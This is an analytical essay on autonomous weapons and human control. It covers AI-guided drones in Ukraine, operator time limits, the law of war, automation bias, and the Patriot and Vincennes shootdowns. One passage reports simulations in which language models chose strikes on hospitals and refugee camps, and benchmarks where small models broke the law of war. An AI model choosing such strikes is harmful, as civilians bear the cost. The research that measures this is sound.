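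A fibre-optic cable avoids this problem. The drone unrolls the cable as it flies, so the pilot keeps video and control until impact. RUSI's Robert Tollast describes such drones as immune to jamming, though the cable can tangle or break. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had turned out far more effective than AI-based targeting. A soldier in the same article said the AI systems he had tested were raw and struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. A cable is impractical for strikes at hundreds of kilometres, but over short distances it often lets an army defeat jamming without giving up human control.

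### How common they are and what the operator decides

Self-guiding drones have spread quickly from a small base. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year, by CSIS's count. By November 2025, there were dozens of guidance systems, some installed in thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025. In 2026, it reached "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes up to about 240 kilometres away. None of these sources gives the share of attacks in which a drone finishes the flight alone.

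In most accounts, a person still picks the target. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes military AI in Ukraine as mainly human-in-the-loop. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand, with neural networks steering the last stretch. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all deployed systems kept people substantially involved, especially in choosing the target.

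The LITAVR, a drone that hunts other aircraft, follows the same sequence. The system highlights a target at up to 2 kilometres, according to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*. The operator checks it by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the drone steers itself towards the target. The operator can still adjust the thrust or detonate the drone.

These drones do the essential part of the operator's work, but a person still authorises the attack, so they do not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and could adjust the aim onto a car after he had set a point from two or three kilometres away. In that case the person chooses roughly what to hit and the software selects the exact object, which blurs the line between these drones and autonomous weapons.

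Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with about six Molniya drones that transmitted no radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They believe that someone programmed the drones to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software selected the final target, for example propane tanks. One drone killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukraine considers these the first documented civilian deaths of this kind.

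The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody controlled the drones in flight. The account of how the drones selected targets comes from Ukrainian experts who examined the stored images and code. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Sources disagree about how often Russia uses such drones. Three days before the strike, Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, relayed a claim by the Ukrainian commentator "Flash" that Russia was using them en masse around the city. In October, Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells guidance modules, said in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) that it was probably hard to speak of mass use yet, though he admitted he did not have the full picture. There is good evidence of repeated testing but much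 less of mass use.

Ukraine is moving in the same direction, although Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Ukrainian rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The article also repeats a manufacturer's claim that ten autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own.

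Errors build up when nobody is watching, which is one practical reason for restraint. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone, goes wrong on the way and becomes a danger to its own side or to civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, at least to bring the drone to the right area. If the drone then searches that area by itself, the operator has chosen a place and a type of target but not the particular object.

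### How many drones one person can supervise

Self-guiding drones could also let a small army control more weapons. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that Ukraine wants to reduce the number of decisions each operator has to make, so that one person could run many systems at once. Večernji list's *Budućnost ratovanja* describes Fedorov's vision of a thousand operators directing 100,000 or more FPV drones, or at least 100 each.

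CSIS describes Ukraine's drone swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, as still small-scale experiments. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people still operated the machines manually by remote control.

How many drones one operator can handle depends mostly on how many need a decision at the same time. If a hundred drones reach their targets within one minute, the operator has 0.6 seconds for each, about as long as a choice reaction takes. If the attacks are spread over an hour, the operator has 36 seconds for each. At 3 seconds per approval, one person can handle at most twenty attacks a minute. At 9 seconds, the time the officer over Serbia had, the maximum is six. These limits leave out pauses and the time needed to work out which drone is which, so real limits would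 be lower.

An army can let one person watch a hundred drones on their way to an area and still require approval for each attack, if few of the drones find targets at the same time. If many do, the army can delay some attacks or bring in more operators. Defenders have less choice, because the attacker decides when the drones arrive. Big Think's *Hyperwar* warns that large swarms could overload the people defending against them, but considers swarming across a whole battlefield decades away, if it happens at all.

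### Cyber defence

According to the Cipher Brief article, the case for removing people is easiest to make in cyber defence. Attackers write programs called exploits to take advantage of software flaws, or vulnerabilities, and defenders fix the flaws with patches. According to the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first observed exploit fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to less than a week and then less than a day in 2026. The tracker projects an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

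AI tools can now find a flaw and propose a patch, which a person then reviews. According to the essay, this review can delay the patch long enough for attackers to exploit the flaw first. The clock alone does not prove that this happens at present. If attackers need most of a day, there is still time for a half-hour review. There would not be if the projections came true, but they extend a trend only a few years old. The clock also records the first attack anywhere, and most organisations that use the software will not be the first victim.

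The number of flaws may be the more immediate problem. The essay mentions that Anthropic, an AI company, reported in early 2026 that its model Claude had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. If each patch took half an hour to check, one reviewer would need more than 250 hours, or over six working weeks. Defenders can share the work, but AI tools may find flaws faster than organisations can hire reviewers.

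Speed is a stronger reason for automation when a mistake is easy to undo. There is a good case for letting machines install some software patches on their own, mainly because staff can usually restore the previous version if something breaks. The author accepts that this reasoning does not apply to killing people, and wants rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects.

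### Deadlines that armies choose

Many attacks have no tight deadline. A bridge, a factory or an ammunition depot will usually still be there tomorrow, so staff can spend hours or days checking the intelligence, consulting lawyers and choosing a time when fewer civilians are nearby. But even a planned attack can lose its radio link at the end. In June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases that people had chosen well in advance and, by its own account, hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed themselves when they detected targets.

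In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish two ways in which decision-makers run short of time. The shortage is *inherent* when the situation itself sets the deadline, as in a warning of nuclear attack. It is *induced* when an organisation makes people keep up with its machines, as the Israeli army reportedly did with target lists in Gaza. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini developed the distinction for software that advises people, but it also helps sort the cases above. A lost link is a separate problem, because a person may have plenty of time and still be unable to reach the weapon.

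| Case | Time for a person | Where the pressure comes from | What a person can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired at an armoured vehicle | None; the defence reacts in milliseconds | Inherent | Whether to switch the defence on |
| Eight fast missiles attacking a ship (illustrative) | About 7 s in all | Inherent | One or two shots, a single approval for all, or automatic mode |
| Eight slower missiles attacking a ship (illustrative) | About 50 s in all | Inherent, but there is enough time | Each shot |
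| Drone with a marked target and a jammed link | Often minutes before marking; none after the link fails | Lost contact | Which target to attack, but not whether to abort later |
| Drone built without an antenna | As long as needed before launch; none afterwards | A design choice | The area and the types of target |
| One operator with 100 drones attacking in the same minute | 0.6 s per drone | Induced | Each attack, if commanders spread them out or add operators |
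| Patching a software flaw | Less than a day on average in 2026 | Inherent in part; staffing also matters | Risky patches one by one, routine patches by a general rule |
| Planned strike on a fixed building | Hours or days | Usually none, unless commanders set a quota or a deadline | The target, the weapon, the timing and the expected harm |

The speed argument is strongest in the first two rows, where people defend themselves against objects already flying at them. It is weakest for the planned strike, because a commander who rushes the decision gains little and loses the chance to find a mistake. When one operator has a hundred drones, time is short because the army has chosen to save money and staff. It may have good reasons for that choice, but it cannot then claim that physical limits made it impossible for a person to decide in time.

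Earlier choices also affect deadlines that seem inherent. In the ship example, a radar aircraft extends the deadline from seven seconds to about four minutes. A navy that decides not to buy one, or sends a ship close to an enemy coast without one, accepts the shorter deadline long before the missile appears. An opponent can still shorten the deadline by attacking faster, whatever the navy has bought.

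## Can a machine make the judgements that the law of war requires?

People with enough time to decide can still decide badly, and the law of war sets standards for the decision itself. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The treaty has no rule on machines that choose targets, so both sides of the debate argue from provisions written for human attackers.

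### Three rules and the people they address

*Distinction*, in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only the military ones. Shape may be enough to identify a tank, but people's status often depends on what they are doing. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection when they clearly express an intention to surrender, or when wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, provided they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. If in doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, school or place of worship has no military use.

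*Proportionality*, in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the number of dead does not alone determine whether an attack was lawful.

Article 57 requires an attacker to take *precautions* to spare civilians. These include verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and warning civilians unless circumstances rule it out. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, as the officer over Serbia did when he saw the steeple. Queguiner, writing in the journal of the International Committee of the Red Cross, stresses that these duties extend only to what is "feasible". Staff with two days to plan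 a strike must therefore do more checking than a crew under fire.

Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, and a weapon cannot take over their duty. Opponents of autonomous weapons can infer that a person must examine each target. Supporters can answer that commanders fulfil the duty by choosing a weapon reliable enough for the place and limiting where and how long it searches. The wording allows both readings.

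The duty to cancel is harder to reconcile with a weapon that has no link to its operators. If a school bus stops beside the target, no operator will see it. The software would have to detect the bus, understand why it matters and break off the attack.

### A rocket launcher behind a block of flats

An invented example shows which parts of a proportionality decision a computer could handle. An army finds a rocket launcher in a yard behind a block of flats. It can drop a bomb that is deadly within 40 metres or fire a small missile that is deadly within 15. Staff estimate that 12 civilians are inside the larger circle and 2 inside the smaller one, and that each would have a 50% chance of dying. Multiplying the number of people by that chance gives 6 expected deaths for the bomb and 1 for the missile.

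| Question | Type of question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the blast reach? | Measurement | 40 m or 15 m |
| How many people are there? | Measurement, often uncertain | 12 or 2 |
| Are they civilians? | Partly observation, partly legal classification | A man carrying a crate may live there or may be loading rockets |
| How likely is the weapon to destroy the launcher? | Measurement | 95% for the bomb, 70% for the missile |
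| How much is destroying it worth? | Evaluation | Depends on what the launcher is about to do and on the wider plan |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Evaluation | No formula |

The missile would cause five fewer expected deaths than the bomb but is 25 percentage points less likely to succeed. With all the measurements unchanged, a commander might reasonably consider even the bomb justified if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, but one expected death may be too many if the launcher has broken down and is waiting for a spare part.

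Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the treaty sets no exchange rate between them. An army could program one into a weapon, for example a limit of two expected civilian deaths per launcher destroyed. The weapon would apply the limit consistently, perhaps more consistently than people would. But whoever set the limit would have weighed lives against advantage in advance, for launchers in general, without knowing what the particular launcher being targeted was about to do.

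American forces have used such numbers to decide who must weigh a strike, rather than whether it is lawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the "non-combatant casualty value", an estimate of the civilian deaths to expect from a strike. In Afghanistan in 2008, a value of 35 reportedly meant that an urban strike needed approval from outside the command, up to the Secretary of Defense.

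Developers could also train software to imitate the evaluation, using commanders' past decisions as examples. The software would then give an answer about the launcher, but nobody could easily check how good it was. When software mistakes a bus for a tank, investigators can identify the error from the wreck. But reasonable commanders disagree about what is excessive, so there is no agreed set of correct answers for testing a machine. Human decisions have the same problem, which armies deal with by having commanders explain their reasoning to lawyers and superiors who can object.

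### Arkin's argument for machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the late 2000s that machines could one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In his view, they would only need to do better than people in the same situation, not be perfect. Soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, none of which a robot feels. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure, even if the enemy destroyed it first. Arkin also expects software to combine information from many sensors faster than people can, and to be less prone to interpreting that information to fit prior expectations. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each intended attack against coded rules and blocks those that break them.

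The strongest part of the argument by Heller (2023), a law professor, is his comparison of autonomous weapons with actual soldiers. He says critics tend to compare these weapons with an idealised human who perceives accurately and reasons well. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) report in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that fatigue, distress and overload slow the reactions of even drone pilots, who are far from the danger, and cause them to make errors.

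People with military experience have made similar claims. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula argues that well-designed autonomous weapons will enhance the ethical use of force, though he assumes that their operators are experienced and know the law. Thomas, a former US special operations chief who advises an AI company, told Defense One (2023) that the military wants AI partly to reduce harm to civilians. He recalled commanders who spent days or months deciding whether to take a shot and still sometimes got it wrong. Both men describe what they expect from the technology and offer no measured results.

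Remote control weakens Arkin's point about self-protection. A Reaper pilot is not in danger either and can also wait before firing, so an army can gain much of this benefit while keeping a person in charge of the weapon. A machine's ability to wait also depends on its design. A small attack drone with a few minutes of battery left cannot keep circling until the situation becomes clear, and an army may not want to sacrifice an expensive robot to be certain about one person.

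Some fatal mistakes come from oversights rather than fear or anger. In early 2026, an American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list compiled over decades. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. They also either missed public information about the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings, or failed to add that information to the database.

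Albergotti relies on former officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign, so the account needs confirmation. If it is right, people failed to verify the target, and software that compares images and searches public records could have helped them. This supports Arkin's point about combining information. But an autonomous weapon that relied on the same outdated list would have hit the school too.

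### The Rangers who shot the wrong people

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) starts from his own mistake and reaches the opposite conclusion. In August 2009, he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Three platoons had landed on a high ridge in the dark to hunt for fighters in a network of camps. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, they had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet (about 2,100 to 3,000 metres). Smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge.

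Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following the patrol and getting closer. Ramos' snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

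He thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he wants it to inform the decision, not make it. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where sensors have little else to confuse with a target. He considers them unable to replace human judgement in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A figure at a window could be hanging up laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers infer intentions from behaviour and context, whereas in his words "AI computes; it does not judge". He rejects the view, which he attributes to former Google CEO Eric Schmidt among others, that more data and computing power will close this gap.

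The firefight does little to support his conclusion. An experienced leader with elite troops, radios and air support made a serious error after twenty hours of fighting, which is what we would expect if Arkin is right. Every report Ramos received pointed the same way, so a machine with only those reports might well have fired too. More information about where the Rangers were could have prevented the mistake, and computers are well suited to tracking friendly positions, as C-RAM shows.

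The story is good evidence for his more modest claim that software should help people check their decisions. It also shows a person accepting responsibility at once, which a machine cannot do, but this concerns accountability rather than accuracy. His case against autonomous weapons in ground combat therefore has to rest on his general argument about intentions and context.

An episode from Somalia in 1992 fits that argument better. In *War and Technology*, French retells how Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine, was ordered to destroy three enemy tanks at the edge of a poor civilian settlement. As his unit approached, the tanks' turrets turned towards it. His superiors and subordinates urged him to fire, but something about the scene made him hesitate. Then the hatches opened and Somali children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing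 in them.

A system that recognised tanks and tracked their turrets would have had strong grounds for reporting a threat. But Arkin could reply that a robot with no fear of being hit could have waited for the first shot. We also hear more about hesitation that saved children than about hesitation that got soldiers killed. We can't tell from one story about a human mistake and another about human restraint which happens more often.

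### When recognition works for the wrong reasons

French gives two well-known examples of how image recognition differs from understanding. Researchers at MIT altered the colours and patterns of a turtle so that Google's software classified it as a rifle. In another experiment, researchers trained a program on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background and a husky otherwise. A program like this can score well in tests but fail when the background changes.

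Both examples are about a decade old, and the researchers deliberately made the husky program bad to see whether people would notice. The examples prove that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in current systems. French also writes that AI trained on cartoon turtles cannot recognise a real one. That claim is out of date, because models trained on large collections of images and text now routinely generalise in this way. Her warning about deliberate deception is less so.

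Better recognition would not remove Ramos' difficulty with the child by the road. The software may correctly identify a child and an object in the child's hands, but the same image can fit several intentions. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know what happened before, what people in that place normally do and sometimes what happens next. Software can also use this information if somebody provides it, but there is almost no public evidence on how reliably it does so in a war.

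The drone attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is the best-documented combat case so far, but it reveals little about how well software recognises targets. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, the drone missed the object its software had selected at a petrol station and exploded nearby. The three civilians died because of that miss, not because the software misidentified them. Even a hit would have raised a legal problem, because a petrol station is normally a civilian object. Whether it is a lawful target depends on its use and military value, which a camera often cannot show.

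No public field data compare how often recognition software and soldiers misidentify people in combat. Armed forces keep most test results secret, and they may not know themselves how the two compare. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports from a September hearing in Washington that the United States has only a limited ability to tell whether AI contributed to civilian harm. A data platform for tracking such harm has lost its funding. The hearing also covered how small changes in the input can change the output of statistical AI systems.

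### How language models handle the rules

There is more public evidence on language models, which armed forces are adopting for planning and advice. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%. The best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4%, and the weakest, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1%. Even strong models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners than on clear-cut rules.

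These scores measure knowledge of the rules, which is only the first step in applying them. In one question, destroying a target would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. Giving that answer doesn't require judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would have to decide.

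*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Nine models had to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Two military-law experts annotated each scenario. The dilemmas included human shields, heritage sites and military targets next to protected buildings. The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but small models that could run on equipment in the field broke it in nearly 70% of the situations where a legal limit applied.

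Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios or compressed the models by storing each internal number in only four bits. Violations fell when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. These results are a problem for putting legal judgement on board a drone, because a drone with a jammed radio link needs a model small enough to carry and may have only seconds to use it, whereas the models that did best run in large data centres. But the 70% figure comes from scenarios that the researchers designed to contain legal traps, so it isn't an estimate of how often a model would break the law in ordinary operations.

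Drinkall tested how models behave over a series of decisions. In each simulated crisis, one model played six countries for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. He ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

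| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | About 17% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | About 67% | 3.47 |

The list described the targets in plain words, so a model that chose to strike a hospital had not mistaken it for a barracks. But six countries taking three actions each in each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets only about 1.4% of the time. The strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. Averaged across all models, the civilian deaths that Drinkall assigned to each strike on a dual-use or civilian target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

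Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on their list were strikes. He also had no human players for comparison, so the results cannot show whether officers would have done better. The models were general-purpose products not adapted for military use, and newer models have since surpassed all three. Still, the differences between the three mean that an army's choice of model affects how much civilian harm its software tends to recommend.

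### Why streets are harder than open sea and sky

Simple arithmetic supports Ramos' distinction between the sky and a city street. Suppose a recognition system correctly classifies 95% of hostile targets and 95% of everything else. A warship's radar picks up 100 fast, low objects approaching the ship, 90 of them missiles. On average, the system flags 85.5 of the missiles and 0.5 of the other objects, so more than 99% of what it flags is hostile.

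Now the same system watches 1,000 people in a city district, of whom 10 are fighters. It flags 9.5 of the fighters, but also 49.5 of the 990 civilians, so only 16% of the people it flags are fighters. For that figure to reach 99%, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 10,000. Soldiers with a 5% error rate would do just as badly, so the calculation doesn't favour people over machines. It does show that good results at sea are very weak evidence of how a system would perform in a city.

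The law also differs somewhat between land and other settings. The detailed rules in *Additional Protocol I* cover attacks that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 adds a shorter duty to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomy itself is a less urgent problem than the spread of modern AI, which is used in a wider range of settings than earlier, more bounded systems were. Phalanx, one of those earlier systems, does not have to infer anyone's intentions.

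Open sea and sky still contain airliners, fishing boats and people whom the law protects, such as a pilot parachuting from an aircraft in distress, whom an attacker may not shoot at. The difficulty of the judgements depends less on whether a place is land or water than on how crowded it is and how far people's status depends on their behaviour. A strait full of fishing boats can be nearly as difficult as a street. A stretch of front line that all civilians have left may be easier, although soldiers there may still surrender.

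## Do the people who supervise these systems catch their mistakes?

Recognition software sometimes mistakes a civilian for a fighter, and armies rely on people to notice. Some approve each attack, some watch a system that fires by itself, and others review lists of proposed targets. In laboratory experiments, people have caught from about a third to roughly nine in ten of the machine's mistakes, so the value of requiring a human reviewer can vary widely.

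### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It usually starts as a sensible shortcut, because checking takes effort and rarely turns anything up when the machine is nearly always right. As people check less, they can follow bad advice (an *error of commission*) or fail to act because no alarm went off (an *error of omission*).

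In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some of the students also had a computer aid, which they knew could be wrong. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

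Loss of vigilance, by contrast, occurs when people watch a screen on which little happens, as in the Air Force's experiment with aircraft icons, or look for something rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

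As machines improve, their mistakes become rarer, which can make them harder for supervisors to catch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engine. The volunteers caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied over time, but only 33% when it stayed constant. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of many studies that found the same pattern. A consistently accurate machine may still lead to fewer errors in total because it makes fewer to begin with, but its supervisor contributes less than their formal role suggests.

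Supervisors can also gradually lose the skill they need to catch mistakes. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate the easy work and leave people the hardest cases, while taking away the practice that would prepare them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. It is an open question whether analysts who no longer build target files from raw intelligence lose skill in the same way.

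### Tests with enemy aircraft

Few experiments have used military tasks. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

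Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more.

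The curve is weaker evidence about mistakes than the title implies, because the main analysis combines correct switches, made after good advice, with mistaken ones, made after bad advice. The factors the researchers measured also explained only about 2% of the variation in switching.

Kahn and colleagues then ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

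The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and treats this as distrust of algorithms. Judging by the number of rounds in the calculation, the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change. This may explain much of the 45%. The same problem would mean that people who started with the right answer gave it up somewhat more often than the reported 8% and 18% of the time.

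Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, which is plausible. But the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. They were also volunteers from one course, and they weren't under fire. The experiment couldn't test errors of omission, because participants never had to notice a problem without a prompt.

### Patriot in 2003: the machine was wrong

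On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path and speed fitted the software's very broad criteria. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, but got no reply. The board thought the transponder had probably lost power.

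The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Their battery was also working alone, because the equipment to connect it to the wider air-defence network had not arrived. According to the board, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since the aircraft was about to change course.

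Ten days later, a Patriot unit killed an American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, in his F/A-18. By Scharre's account, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The launchers were in auto-fire mode, so they fired at once.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers expected. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced only a handful of missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of some 60 batteries, even a very low rate of classification errors was likely to kill somebody. The panel recommended giving operators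 more control over the system.

These inquiries establish that the software was wrong and that the crews acted on it, but not how much of this was automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default. In the Tornado case, even a more sceptical crew would have had almost nothing to check the computer against, because the transponder was silent and they had no second radar picture and only one minute.

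### USS Vincennes in 1988: the data were right

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which could compare what the crew remembered with the data the ship's Aegis system had recorded.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and climbed steadily while transmitting a civilian code. A crew member on the Vincennes reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others then called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The recordings show that it was still climbing when the Vincennes launched its missiles. Fogarty's team thought the F-14 code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment pointed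 at the airport.

The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the aircraft did not answer their radio warnings. They fired only about seven minutes after it took off. Fogarty concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part, as people who expected a fighter interpreted what they saw accordingly. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it posed no threat.

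Aegis recorded the airliner's altitude and code correctly, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system did when they cite the case as one in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so officers relied on others to call it out. Fisher and Kingma (2001), in a study of data quality, add that the system changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and reused the old number for a distant aircraft. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

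| | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A missile approaching the battery, which was wrong | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, which was right |
| What the crew believed | The same as the system | A fighter was descending towards them |
| Time | About one minute to decide | About seven minutes from take-off to launch |
| What made checking difficult | A silent transponder and no link to other radars | A gunfight, no altitude on the large screens and no reply by radio |
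| Deaths | 2 | 290 |

Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but would have made the Patriot problem worse, and telling them to trust it less would have had the opposite effect. In both cases, the crew needed a quick way to check their belief against a second source.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

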